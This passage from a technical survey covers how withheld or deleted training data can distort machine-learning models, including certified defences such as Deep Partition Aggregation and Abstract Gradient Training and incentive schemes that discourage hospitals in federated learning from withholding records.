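An analyst can use this method to see how few records a conclusion depends on. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) cites earlier work in which removing less than 1% of some economic data sets significantly changed the fitted model. But the method applies only to the records the analyst has, so it can't reveal whether someone has already removed others.

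Automated data cleaning doesn't offer much protection either. Zhu and colleagues searched for the most damaging realistic patterns of missing data and tested them on common imputation methods and several automated tools. With less than 10% of one column missing, most methods lost more than 0.05 in AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases. Removing whole rows did more damage than blanking the same share of values. Removing 15% of the rows from a census data set reduced the AUC to below 0.6 for every tool, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

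Earlier tests made these tools look safer because the test designers chose the patterns by hand. The tools' performance can be measured by the F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy and is at most 1. On a diabetes data set with 30% of rows affected, a hand-designed pattern gave an F1 score of 0.87, while the pattern that Zhu and colleagues found gave 0.36. Their pattern depended on whether a patient actually had diabetes, just as the attacker in the income example chose borrowers who had defaulted.

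The same search also weakened conformal prediction, a technique that gives a range designed to contain the right answer with a chosen probability. With less than 30% of one column missing, ranges meant to contain the answer 95% of the time did so 92% of the time. A version designed for missing values reached only 89%, because it assumes that the gaps don't depend on the outcome. Proven defences against such gaps are recent. *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates* (2025) describes itself as the first work on regression with many features to allow an attacker full control over which values are missing.

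### Deletion requests

Privacy laws give people another way to remove training data by letting them require a company to delete their records and undo the records' effect on its model. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025) studied what happens when someone uses such requests to damage a model, in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* When they deleted up to 30% of the examples at random and retrained image classifiers from scratch, accuracy hardly changed. But retraining is expensive, so companies may prefer methods that adjust the existing model to approximate a retrained one.

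Those approximations were fragile. In one test, the researchers deleted 25 images of digits, selected using the model's outputs. Retraining from scratch gave 98.7% accuracy, but one approximate method gave 78.2% and another 11.7%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the deletion method rather than the loss of the images.

As a defence, Jasiorski and colleagues kept 30% of the original training data in reserve and trained the damaged model further on the remaining data plus similar images from the reserve. This raised one model's accuracy from 78.2% to 98.9%, but the worse model recovered only to 87.7%. Randomly chosen replacements did better for that model, reaching 92.7%, so choosing similar images isn't always worthwhile.

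Retraining from scratch protects overall accuracy, but it may not protect the decision about a particular person. Barash and colleagues retrained from scratch after each removal and still changed the decision on the chosen case. To do the same through deletion requests, an attacker would need control over the records whose removal changes that decision. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes malicious requests that change a model's confidence but not its predicted categories, so checking accuracy alone would miss them.

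Many attacks in this area involve more than omission. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) reviews several that require the attacker to plant data before training, and the unlearning requests in *FedMUA* (2025) also alter features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) considers an attacker who blocks selected values, but this happens after training, in live data from connected vehicles.

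### Larger models

Very little research examines omission attacks against large language models. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) calls withholding training data a "less frequent" form of attack. It gives the example of a participant in a shared legal model who withholds every document about one statute. This is expected to reduce the model's knowledge of that statute and increase its errors on it, rather than teach it a specific false answer.

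The closest experimental evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two language models' answers and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. They confirmed each change by recomputing the ranking without those votes. No attacker was involved, and they selected the votes as a worst case, so losing the same number at random would rarely matter as much.

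Developers use the same statistical model to train reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The ranking result doesn't show that reward models are equally sensitive. Even among rankings, those based on MT-bench, which has carefully constructed prompts and expert judgements, were notably more robust than those from Chatbot Arena.

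## Guarantees against removed training examples

An attacker who only removes training records leaves no false records for a bank to find. The bank can instead look for a guarantee that holds whichever records are missing. As in the previous section, the source chooses what data to withhold before training, but here it withholds whole examples.

### The error that withholding can add

Suppose a source withholds a share η of the population's records. A classifier's error over the whole population is a weighted average of its errors on the two parts:

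error = (1 − η) × error on the kept data + η × error on the withheld data.

The error on the withheld data is at most 1, so

error ≤ (1 − η) × error on the kept data + η.

If the source withholds 5% of the population and the classifier misclassifies 2% of the rest, the classifier's overall error is at most 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.069, or 6.9%. The bank can check the 2% by setting aside some of its records and testing the classifier on them. But it cannot use the records it holds to measure the classifier's error on the missing 5%.

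The gap between the error and this limit depends on which records are missing. If the source withholds a random 5%, the classifier does equally well on the missing cases, and its overall error stays at 2%. If the source instead withholds the records of all self-employed borrowers, who make up 5% of the population, the bank receives the same records whether those borrowers would all repay or all default. Its error is exactly 6.9% if it rejects them and they would all have repaid, or if it accepts them and they all default.

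No learning algorithm can remove this risk, because the records contain nothing that distinguishes the two possibilities. The bank could toss a coin for each self-employed applicant. It would be wrong about half of them in either case, which would add 2.5 percentage points to its error rate instead of risking an increase of 5. Or it could assume that income predicts repayment for the self-employed as it does for everyone else. That may well be true, but the bank can't check it with its data.

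### Malicious and nasty noise

Learning theorists have long studied algorithms whose training data an adversary can corrupt. Two of their models differ in how the corrupted examples are chosen. Under malicious noise at rate η, the adversary independently gets control of each example with probability η and may replace it with anything. Under nasty noise at rate η, the adversary sees the whole data set and then chooses which examples to replace. The maximum number it can replace is, on average, a fraction η of the total.

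Only nasty noise covers an adversary who chooses which examples to remove. Suppose 40 of 1,000 loan records come from self-employed borrowers, and η is 5%. A malicious adversary gets control of about 50 records chosen at random, only about two of them from self-employed borrowers. A nasty adversary can remove all 40. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the malicious adversary as roughly one who can add examples but not remove them.

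Nasty noise also covers more than withholding, since the adversary replaces each example it removes with an invented one. Guarantees against nasty noise still apply to a source that only withholds. If the bank knows how many records are missing, it can fill the gaps with arbitrary records to produce a data set that a nasty adversary could have produced. The guarantee may then be needlessly pessimistic.

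With unlimited computing time, the two kinds of noise are about equally manageable. For most problems, the lowest error a deterministic classifier can guarantee is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise, or about 5.3% and 10% when η is 5%. Blanc and colleagues ask whether the gap grows when the algorithm must also be efficient, meaning that it runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

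It doesn't if the algorithm has to work for every possible population. They prove that if an efficient algorithm achieves error ε under malicious noise, another efficient algorithm achieves an error of at most

1.01 × [(1 − η)ε + η]

under nasty noise at the same rate. Apart from the factor of 1.01, this is the bound derived above, and the reasoning is similar. Removing examples has the same effect as drawing them from a different population. An algorithm that works for every population also works for that one, with error ε, and the removed share adds at most η.

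The answer changes if the algorithm is built for one known distribution of cases, because removing examples then produces a distribution it wasn't designed for. In this setting, for any number r, there is a learning problem that an efficient algorithm can solve accurately under malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient algorithm can reach even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie most of cryptography.

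The learning problem in the proof hides a secret key in the examples, one bit at a time. A malicious adversary can add an example that contradicts a true one, but the learner receives both and can detect that the bit is unreliable. A nasty adversary can delete the true example and leave only the false one, so the learner has no warning. A source that can only withhold examples can delete those that reveal a bit, but it can't put false ones in their place, and a learner given the expected frequency of each kind of example can detect the gap. The result therefore shows the danger of removing true examples while also adding false ones, and withholding alone may be much less harmful.

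Blanc and colleagues also find a class of algorithms for which the gap between malicious and nasty noise is small even with a known distribution. These algorithms ignore contradictory pairs, meaning their output stays the same if someone adds the same case twice with opposite labels. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at some rate, then some efficient algorithm tolerates nasty noise at nearly half that rate.

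### Reaching the lowest possible error

Under nasty noise, a classifier can achieve an error below 2η if it makes some decisions at random. Blanc showed in separate work that the error can be reduced to η + ε, where ε is small and shrinks as the data grow, but the algorithm was not efficient. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) achieve the same error efficiently in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*. Their adversary is essentially the nasty one described above, which removes an example for each one it adds.

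The usual error bound of 2η comes from counting mistakes. Suppose the bank picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the corrupted sample. The true rule makes mistakes only on the invented examples, a share η at most, so the chosen rule makes at most that many. But its mistakes may all fall on genuine examples, and it may also be wrong about every example the adversary removed, for a total of 2η.

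If the source only withholds records, the first half of this sum disappears. Every remaining record is true, so the true rule makes no mistakes on the sample, and neither does the chosen one. With enough data, an ordinary method that minimises errors on the sample therefore guarantees an error rate of about η, the withheld share, as long as the bank's candidate rules include a perfect one. Blanc extended this guarantee to an adversary who can also invent data, and Klivans and colleagues found efficient ways to achieve it.

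Both methods use randomness because no deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below 2η in general. For each candidate rule, they estimate how much of the sample the adversary must have changed if that rule were true. They then seek a random mixture of rules whose error, if any given candidate were true, would be no larger than the amount estimated for that candidate. Blanc's algorithm searches for the mixture directly, which is slow, while Klivans and colleagues build it up over many rounds. In the example of the self-employed, the adversary must have changed 5% of the data if "they all repay" is true, and also if "they all default" is true. Classifying them by coin toss gives an error of 2.5% in either case, which is within the 5% limit.

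To estimate these amounts, the method needs a second, unlabeled sample from the same population, with no examples withheld. A bank might have one if it keeps every loan application itself and gets repayment records from an outside agency. If the same source can withhold examples from both samples, comparing them doesn't reveal the missing examples, and the guarantee no longer holds.

"Efficient" also has a theoretical meaning here. One version of the method relies on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest mistakes, which is NP-hard for linear classifiers. Another version avoids the subroutine if the features follow a suitable distribution, such as a normal one. For a linear classifier with d features, its running time then grows roughly as d to the power 1/ε². At ε = 0.1 the exponent is around 100, which makes this version impractical for a bank's data at that accuracy.

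### Deep Partition Aggregation

A bound on average error doesn't tell an applicant whether missing records changed the decision in her own case. A certificate does. It proves that a given prediction stays the same if someone removes or adds at most a stated number of training examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates by putting every decision to a vote:

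1. Sort the training examples into k parts with a hash function, which turns the contents of an example into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder to choose the part.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
3. Show each new case to all k classifiers and return the category with the most votes.

The hash function must depend only on the example itself. If the bank assigned its records to parts in rotation, removing the first record would move every other record to a different part. Training must also give the same result every time, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed.

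Removing one example then changes one part, and so at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the margin by two. The certificate therefore covers up to half the margin in removals, rounded down.

Suppose 250 classifiers vote 170 to 80 to accept an applicant. The margin is 90, so the certificate covers 45 removals. Even if each of them turned a vote, the result would be 125 to 125. (A tie goes to whichever category the bank has fixed in advance. If that is rejection, the certificate covers 44.)

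In practice, the bank has only the records that remain, so it needs to know whether restoring the missing ones would change its decision. Adding an example, like removing one, changes only one part, so the same count applies. If the remaining records give a vote of 170 to 80 and no more than 45 records are missing, the full data would have led to the same decision.

Replacing an example means removing one and adding another. The hash function may send the new example to a different part from the old one, so a single replacement can change two votes. A vote of 170 to 80 is therefore safe against only 22 replacements. A source that blanks one value in a record can also change two votes, because the altered record may end up in a different part.

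Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image datasets. The last column gives the largest number of training examples removed or added for which the method still classified at least half the test images correctly with a certificate.

| Images | Training examples | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Removals or additions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
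| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs, ten classes | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs, ten classes | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs, ten classes | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With k parts, no certificate can cover more than k/2 removals, so large certificates need many parts, which leaves fewer examples in each. This hardly matters for the digits. Classifiers trained on about 20 images each are right only half the time, but 3,000 of them together are right 93.4% of the time. Photographs are harder to learn from a few examples, so increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 lowers both the accuracy and the number of removals covered.

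The certificates cover the removal of up to 0.85% of the training set for digits and 0.018% for photographs. The attacks by Barash and colleagues, described in the previous section, could remove up to √n of n training examples, which would be about 245 of the digits or 224 of the photographs. The typical certificate for a digit covers that many removals, but the typical one for a photograph covers far fewer.

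The method also requires a lot of computation. Training 3,000 classifiers on the digits takes about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor, although the bank could spread the work over several. The bank then has to store all 3,000 classifiers and run them for every decision.

Levine and Feizi offer a stronger variant for cases where the adversary can change only labels. Every classifier first learns general features from all the images without their labels, then uses the labels from its own part of the data. On the photographs, a version with 1,000 parts reached 89.0% accuracy, and its guarantee covered 392 changed labels. By the same reasoning, the variant would protect a bank from a source that withholds repayment outcomes but not applications, since a missing outcome also affects only one part. It would not protect against the removal of whole records, because every classifier learns from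 every unlabelled example, so one removal could change all the votes.

### Finite Aggregation

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gets larger certificates by using each example in more than one training set. It splits the data into kd parts instead of k, and copies each part into d of kd training sets, one per classifier. Each classifier still learns from about 1/k of the data, but there are d times as many classifiers.

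Removing one example can now change d of the kd votes, the same share as before. The improvement comes from knowing which votes can change. Suppose there are 1,000 classifiers and each example goes to four of them. At worst, removing an example switches four votes from the winner to the runner-up and reduces the margin by eight. But if one of the four classifiers already votes for the runner-up, only the other three can switch to it, and the margin falls by at most six.

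If every example is in this position and the vote is 750 to 250, the margin of 500 withstands 83 removals. The simpler method in effect counts eight votes per removal, which would give only 62. In general, the bank works out the possible damage for each small part, adds up the largest values and checks whether the total exceeds the margin.

In tests, the gains were smaller than in this example. At the same accuracy as Deep Partition Aggregation, the share of test images with a certificate rose by up to 3.05 percentage points for digits, 3.87 for photographs and 4.77 for traffic signs. The method also requires d times as much training. If d were 16, the 50-part version for photographs would need 800 classifiers, and training them on one processor would take about 20 hours instead of 75 minutes.

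Wang and colleagues also compare the simpler method, Deep Partition Aggregation, with two that train classifiers on random samples of the data. On photographs, Deep Partition Aggregation correctly classified and certified more than 46% of test images against ten changes to the training data and about 34% against twenty. The figures for the random methods were below 40% and below 25%, and their certificates had a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

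### Abstract Gradient Training

Voting methods require the bank to replace its classifier with hundreds of small ones. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2026) certifies a single neural network instead. It computes a range for each of the network's parameters, the numbers the network learns in training. The range contains every value the parameter could have reached if up to k training examples had been missing.

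Each step of training a network normally uses a batch of examples. The training algorithm calculates how each example would change every parameter, then moves the parameters by a small multiple of the average. Suppose that for one parameter, the five examples in a batch give decreases of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which average 4. Without the 10, the average would be 2.5, and without the 1, it would be 4.75. If the multiple is 0.1, the parameter falls by 0.4 on the full batch, and by between 0.25 and 0.475 if at most one example is missing.

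The next step starts from this range instead of a single number, so each example also gives a range of values. The method takes the smallest and largest possible averages, widens the parameter's range accordingly, and repeats this until training ends. To certify a decision, the bank runs the applicant's file through the network using ranges for all the parameters. If the lowest possible score for the winning category is above the highest possible score for every other category, no set of up to k removals could have changed the decision.

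The ranges are wider than they need to be. At each step, the method assumes the worst removals for each parameter separately, although no single set of missing examples could be the worst for all of them. It also allows k removals from every batch, rather than k from the whole data set. The extra width builds up during training and grows with the depth of the network.

An exact calculation is possible but slow. Sosnin and colleagues tried one on a model with only ten parameters, 128 training examples and one possibly wrong label. It reduced the total width of the ranges from 340 to 15, but took 54 minutes instead of two seconds.

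Of the kinds of tampering that they compared on a simple two-dimensional problem, removal gave the largest certified regions. An invented example can push a parameter in any direction, while a removal only takes away a push that the method has already measured. More detailed results for removal come from a companion paper, Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024), in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*:

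- On 3,000 artificial points in two clusters, the method certified most predictions against up to about 150 removals.
- On scans of the retina, it handled up to five times as many changes when they were all removals as when someone could also add examples.
- On 40,000 film reviews, it could certify some predictions against 50 removals combined with 50 additions. Against removals alone, it certified a similar share for about twice that number. Accuracy was close to 80%, and training took 55 seconds instead of 25.
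- On 5.5 million credit card records, certifying 95% of test cases against 50 changes required batches of more than a million records for a network with four layers.

The batches have to be large because 50 missing records change an average less when it covers more records. The credit card test did not examine how such large batches affect accuracy, so it shows how the method scales but not that the resulting model would be useful.

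Sosnin and colleagues also compared their method with the label-only variant of Deep Partition Aggregation on handwritten digits with changed labels. Their method took seconds, while they put the voting method's time at about 20 hours. But the voting method gave stronger guarantees at every attack size they tested.

The certificates for removal also cover only records that disappear after the bank has collected them. They show that the bank could lose k of the records it now holds without changing a decision. They do not show whether a decision would change if someone added records that a source had withheld before the bank received the data. Wicker and colleagues have a version for additions, but it has to allow for any record at all, since nobody knows what the missing records contain. To keep the ranges finite, it limits how far one example can move a parameter, which can make the network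 less accurate.

The guarantee also assumes that the order of the data, the starting values and the training settings stay the same. If the absence of some records changes how the bank shuffles the rest, the basic certificate doesn't apply.

### How far the certificates reach

A certificate guarantees that a prediction matches what the full data would have given, but not that the prediction is right. Suppose the full data contain twelve self-employed borrowers and the bank trains one classifier on each of 250 parts. At most twelve classifiers would be trained on a self-employed borrower. If most of the other 238 vote to reject a self-employed applicant, the bank can certify that the twelve missing records would not have changed the rejection, even if all twelve borrowers repaid and their records should have made a difference.

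Sosnin and colleagues therefore distinguish a prediction that is certified stable from one that is certified correct. The bank can certify that a prediction is correct only if it already knows the right answer. It knows the answers for the test cases used to calculate the accuracy figures above, but not for a new applicant.

Every certificate also depends on how many records are missing, which nobody observes. The bank can prove that a decision stands if at most 45 records are missing, but it can't tell from the data whether 45 or 4,500 are. It could still report the limit with each decision and compare it with outside evidence, such as a public register of loans. It could then check decisions with narrow margins first.

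When customers ask a company to delete their records, the company knows how many training examples are being removed because it can count the requests. Some companies might split their data among several models so that a deletion affects only one, and take that model offline while they retrain it. Someone could then shut down the service by sending enough deletion requests to affect every model. Wicker and colleagues suggest that a model with certificates for k removals could keep answering the questions those certificates cover until the company has received more than k requests.

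Certificates are stated in terms of individual examples removed, but a real source may withhold all of its data. Suppose one lender holds back 500 records that would have gone into the bank's 250 parts. The hash function would have spread them over about 216 parts, so a certificate for 45 removals gives no guarantee here.

The bank could hash the name of the source instead of the contents of the record. All of a lender's records would then go into the same part, and a vote of 170 to 80 would be safe against the loss of any 45 lenders, however many records each one holds. This works only if the bank knows who supplied each record and lenders cannot register under several names. Hashing by source also makes the parts uneven. If one lender held a fifth of all the records, they would all go into one part, leaving less data for the other 249 classifiers, but they would still affect only one vote.

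If that lender is the only one with records on the self-employed, just one classifier in 250 learns anything about them. Losing those records would then do the bank little harm, because it makes almost no use of them anyway. If the bank wants to use them, it will have to give the lender a reason to share.

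## Organisations that keep back data from a shared model

Organisations that train a model together need a reason to share their data, and a certificate doesn't give them one. When hospitals use federated learning, each keeps its patient records on its own computers and trains a copy of the model there. It sends the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them with the other hospitals' changes and returns an improved model for the next round. The server's operator is the decision maker and the hospitals are the sources. The hospitals withhold data before training, usually to save money or protect their reputations rather than to damage the model.

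### Free-riding

Each hospital pays for labelling and computing and bears the privacy risk of its own data, while all of them benefit from the finished model. Suppose four similar hospitals train a model whose error rate is 1/(S + 1) when they supply S hundred records in total, and each finds collecting 100 records as bad as one extra percentage point of error. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) uses a more general version of this error formula.

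A hospital working alone would collect 900 records. The last hundred lower its error from 11.1% to 10%, but another hundred would lower it only to 9.1%, which is not worth the cost. If four such hospitals share a model and three of them already supply a total of 900 records, the fourth has no reason to add any. The four therefore stop at 900 in total, and the shared model is no more accurate than one hospital's own. Additional records would lower the error for all four, so the group would do best with 1,900.

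| Arrangement | Total records | Error | Combined burden in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital trains alone | 3,600 | 10% | 76 |
| Shared model, free choice | 900 | 10% | 49 |
| Best plan for the group | 1,900 | 5% | 39 |

The combined burden adds the four error rates to the cost of collecting the records.

Besides supplying too few records, a hospital can supply an unrepresentative selection. Suppose it has records of 1,000 operations, 100 of which led to complications, and it leaves out 80 of those 100. It still supplies 920 records, but their complication rate is 2.2% instead of 10%. Counting records would hardly reveal this, and the shared model would greatly underestimate the operation's risk.

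### Setting each hospital's share

*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) studies hospitals whose patient populations differ. Each hospital wants an error of at most ε on its own patients, with probability at least 1 − δ, and, provided it meets this target, wants to supply as few records as possible. Each could reach the target alone at an acceptable cost.

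Suppose there are two kinds of patient, and the model classifies patients of either kind correctly once its training data include one record of that kind. The first kind makes up 98% of one hospital's patients and 2% of the other's, and the second kind makes up the rest. Both hospitals want an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, so each needs the data to include both kinds. One record from each hospital is enough, because together they cover both kinds 96% of the time. But if one hospital supplies nothing, the other must collect 149 records to be 95% sure of including its rarer kind. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither hospital can do better by changing only its own contribution.

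Sometimes no fixed set of contributions is stable. In another of the paper's examples, three hospitals are arranged in a circle, and each reaches its target if either it or the next hospital supplies one record. Each therefore wants to contribute exactly when the next one doesn't. Contributors and non-contributors would have to alternate around the circle, which is impossible with three. An equilibrium exists only if hospitals choose their contributions at random.

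Procaccia and colleagues also prove that even the best equilibrium can require arbitrarily many times more records than the plan that uses the fewest. In their example, one hospital is satisfied with any candidate rule, so it supplies nothing, although its records would save the other a lot of work. But the ratio grows very slowly. With 95% confidence and a target error of one in a million, the best equilibrium here takes about 1.8 times the minimum number of records. The outcome with 149 records instead of two is a more practical worry.

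A planner could avoid both problems by telling each hospital how many records to supply. Finding the plan that uses the fewest records is difficult, because even with a single hospital, deciding whether a given number of records is enough is NP-hard. The difficulty again comes from set cover, since the records must together rule out every bad rule.

Procaccia and colleagues approximate the cheapest plan with a linear program. Take two candidate rules that disagree on more than ε of some hospital's patients. Let pᵢ be the share of hospital i's patients on whom they disagree, and mᵢ the number of records that hospital i supplies. The chance that no record distinguishes the two rules is the product of (1 − pᵢ) to the power mᵢ over all hospitals. With H candidate rules, the program keeps this chance at or below δ/H for every such pair. Taking logarithms gives a condition that is linear in the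 mᵢ:

Σ mᵢ · log(1/(1 − pᵢ)) ≥ log(H/δ).

The true rule has fewer than H rivals, so the chance that any bad one survives is at most δ. Any successful plan must meet the same condition with log(1/δ) on the right, so the cheapest such plan, multiplied by log(H/δ)/log(1/δ), satisfies the program. The program's solution therefore costs at most log(H/δ)/log(1/δ) times the minimum, before rounding up to whole records.

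The example with two kinds of patient has four candidate rules, and the program requires 1.1 records from each hospital, which rounds up to two. The total of four records is twice the minimum but far below 149. In a test on handwriting data, the program required 1.67 times the minimum with five candidate rules and 4.2 times with fifty.

The planner has to learn the pᵢ from the hospitals, and a hospital might misreport them to get a smaller share of the work. Procaccia and colleagues prevent this by refunding each hospital the full cost of its records, plus or minus a fixed amount. A hospital then cares only about whether the model meets its target. An honest report guarantees that it will, so a hospital cannot gain by misreporting.

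For two hospitals and a broad class of approximate plans, provably no other payment based only on contributions has this property. If the payment for one more record were above or below its cost, a hospital would sometimes gain by misreporting to change the plan by one record. Someone must therefore fund the refunds, although fixed entry fees can recover some of the money.

Refunds remove the financial motive for supplying too few records, provided the planner knows what a record costs and can verify how many each hospital used. Procaccia and colleagues suggest verifying the number with cryptographic proofs or auditable records. But the planner also assumes that each hospital draws its records at random. A hospital that leaves out complications to protect its reputation gets the same refund per record, so it still has a reason to leave them out.

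Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, also address how much data sources contribute. Each source reports the size of its dataset in every round and adjusts that size as training proceeds. In tests on two public image datasets, the sizes stabilised and the shared model remained competitive.

### Paying for contributions of different value

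Payments can also come from the other hospitals. Alkarmi and colleagues compare two schemes in which the payments add up to zero. The first uses the Shapley value, the average amount that a source's data adds to everyone's total benefit across all the orders in which the sources could join. Each source receives or pays the amount that makes its benefit equal to its Shapley value.

Paying sources according to their Shapley value leads them to supply too much data, even though it sounds fair. In the example with four similar hospitals, each would supply about 1,100 records. The error would fall to 2.2%, but the combined burden would be 53 points, compared with 49 without payments. This happens because the Shapley value includes what a hospital's records would add to small groups with little data, where each record is worth more than in the full group.

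The second scheme, the Externality mechanism, refunds each source's costs and charges the source for the data it uses, at a price equal to what a little more data would be worth to that source. Here the mechanism leads to the best plan, which is 1,900 records in total. Each hospital supplies 475, and its refund equals its charge.

The schemes differ more when one hospital's records are more useful to some hospitals than to others. Alkarmi and colleagues show that Shapley payments can then leave a source worse off than if it had trained alone, even when every source's data help all the others. In a simulation with three sources of handwritten-digit images, some sources left under Shapley payments once records became moderately expensive. The Externality mechanism never leaves a source worse off than training alone, as long as no source's data harm another and each source's data help at least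 three sources, including itself. However, it can divide the benefits unevenly. In one example, one source received 80% of its Shapley value and another received 139%.

If a source's data harm the others on balance, the Externality mechanism charges it so much that it would do better alone. Shapley payments can still keep such a source in the shared model, because they also compensate it for harm it suffers from the others. Neither scheme detects selective withholding. Both assume that all records from one source are equally useful, so a hospital that withholds records of complications still gets the same credit for each record it supplies.

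### When good contributors leave

A hospital can also withhold all its data by leaving the shared model. Suppose three hospitals want a model for the same target population, but their data are biased by 0, 4 and 8 percentage points. Each has enough records to reduce the random part of its error to 6 points, so their errors when training alone are 6, 10 and 14. If they pool equal amounts of data, the random part falls to 6/√3, or about 3.5, and the average bias is 4, so the shared model's error is about 7.5. The first hospital leaves because its error is only 6 when it trains alone. The other two would then have a shared error of 6/√2 + 6, or about 10.2, so the second hospital, whose error alone is 10, leaves as well.

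Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024) prove in *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* that when the server doesn't know the quality of each source's data, good sources can leave until only the worst remains, or none does. This differs from Grossman's unravelling, in which strong sources come forward until nobody stays silent.

If the quality of each source's data were known, the server would let every source use the model but request records only from those with the best data. It would request fewer records from the very best of these, because they gain least from the collaboration. But if sources report the quality themselves, every contributor claims the highest quality to do less work. The server can then no longer reduce the workload of the contributors whose data really is the best, so they leave.

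The model assumes that sources decide whether to stay by comparing upper bounds on their error, in which biases always add up. In practice, one hospital's bias may cancel another's, so a shared model could be more accurate than the bound suggests and good sources might stay.

The server can prevent the collapse by checking the quality of each source's data instead of asking the source to report it. It requests a few records from each source and compares them with a small sample from the target population. For a yes-or-no classification, it reverses the labels on the source's records, mixes them with the target sample and looks for a rule that fits both. If the source's data resemble the target population, the reversed labels contradict the target's and no rule can fit both well, so finding such a rule shows that the source's data are different. The server then sets each source's contribution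 according to the estimated quality of its data. Capitaine and colleagues prove that full participation is an equilibrium with high probability under this scheme.

The check gives good sources a reason to stay, but it assumes that each source draws its records at random. A hospital could pass with a representative sample and then leave out complications from the records it supplies later.

### Comparing each submission with the rest

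To discourage selection, a reward has to depend on what the records contain. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, compare each source's submission with everyone else's. Their starting point is a standard test of whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution. Let F_X(t) be the share of values in X that are no greater than t. For sets X and Y with n and m values, the Cramér–von Mises statistic is

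nm/(n + m)² · Σ [F_X(z) − F_Y(z)]²,

where z runs over all n + m values. The statistic is close to zero when the two sets have similar distributions.

Using this statistic directly as a penalty can reward dishonesty. In one simulation with yes-or-no data, a source could lower its penalty by adding invented values. Clinton and colleagues therefore turn the comparison into a prediction. The server picks one value T at random from the other sources' data and calls the remaining values Z. It uses source i's submission to predict the share of Z that is no greater than T, and the source's loss is the squared error:

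L = [E(F_Z(T) | submission, T) − F_Z(T)]².

The server predicts by combining the submission with a prior, a stated belief about which distributions are likely. If the source submits all its data truthfully, this prediction has the smallest expected squared error of any based on that data. If the source alters or withholds data, the server makes a different prediction from the same underlying data, which cannot be better on average. Honest submission is therefore an equilibrium, and sending more true data lowers the expected loss whenever one more record would change the prediction.

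This covers both kinds of withholding, but only if the other sources are honest and everyone's data comes from the same distribution. If every other hospital hid its complications, an honest one would make bad predictions and be penalised.

The server can base each source's reward on its loss, either by paying the source less as its loss rises or by training that source's model on fewer of the other sources' records. Under the second scheme, an honest source gets on average half the benefit it could have gained from the others' data. The server also has to examine the submitted data, and many hospitals join federated learning to avoid that.

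It is hard to state a prior for text or images, so Clinton and colleagues offer a simpler version that uses the share in the submission itself as the prediction, sometimes after adding some of the other sources' data. They prove that dishonesty can lower the expected loss by at most

¼ · (1/a + 1/b),

where a is the number of records behind the prediction and b is the number in Z. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. An honest source's expected loss is never more than this amount, and no loss can be negative, so the gain from dishonesty could not be larger anyway.

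Under the simpler version, an organisation can benefit from withholding data selectively. Suppose a hospital has 13 complications in 100 operations and knows that the rate elsewhere is 10%. By leaving out three complications, it reports a rate of 10.3% and cuts its loss by about 99%. In the version with a prior, the server would already have used common knowledge about the usual rate.

The experiments tested invented data rather than withheld data. In one, a source with 500 real questions about encyclopaedia articles added 500 written by a language model, and its average loss under the simpler version rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. In another, a source with 1,000 photographs of flowers added 1,000 generated ones, and the loss rose from 0.0002 to 0.0032. In both cases, the loss was also higher for invented data under standard statistical tests.

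Data-sharing consortia already exist, including one for freight prices that Clinton and colleagues cite. They typically give members more access in return for more data. But the evidence for the mechanisms described here consists of proofs and simulations, mostly on public images and text, so it doesn't show how a real hospital would respond to a refund or a penalty.

### When a source's data are honestly different

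Suppose 10% of patients at three city hospitals have a certain condition, compared with 30% at a rural hospital. The rural hospital has 1,000 records, 300 of them from patients with the condition. Under the simpler comparison, its loss is (0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.04 whenever the server picks a patient without the condition. If it withholds 222 of the 300 records, its rate falls to 10% and its loss to almost zero. The hospital would then earn a larger reward by withholding the cases that the model lacks, even though the reward is meant to encourage honesty. The proof of truthfulness doesn't cover this situation, because it assumes that all the data come from one distribution.

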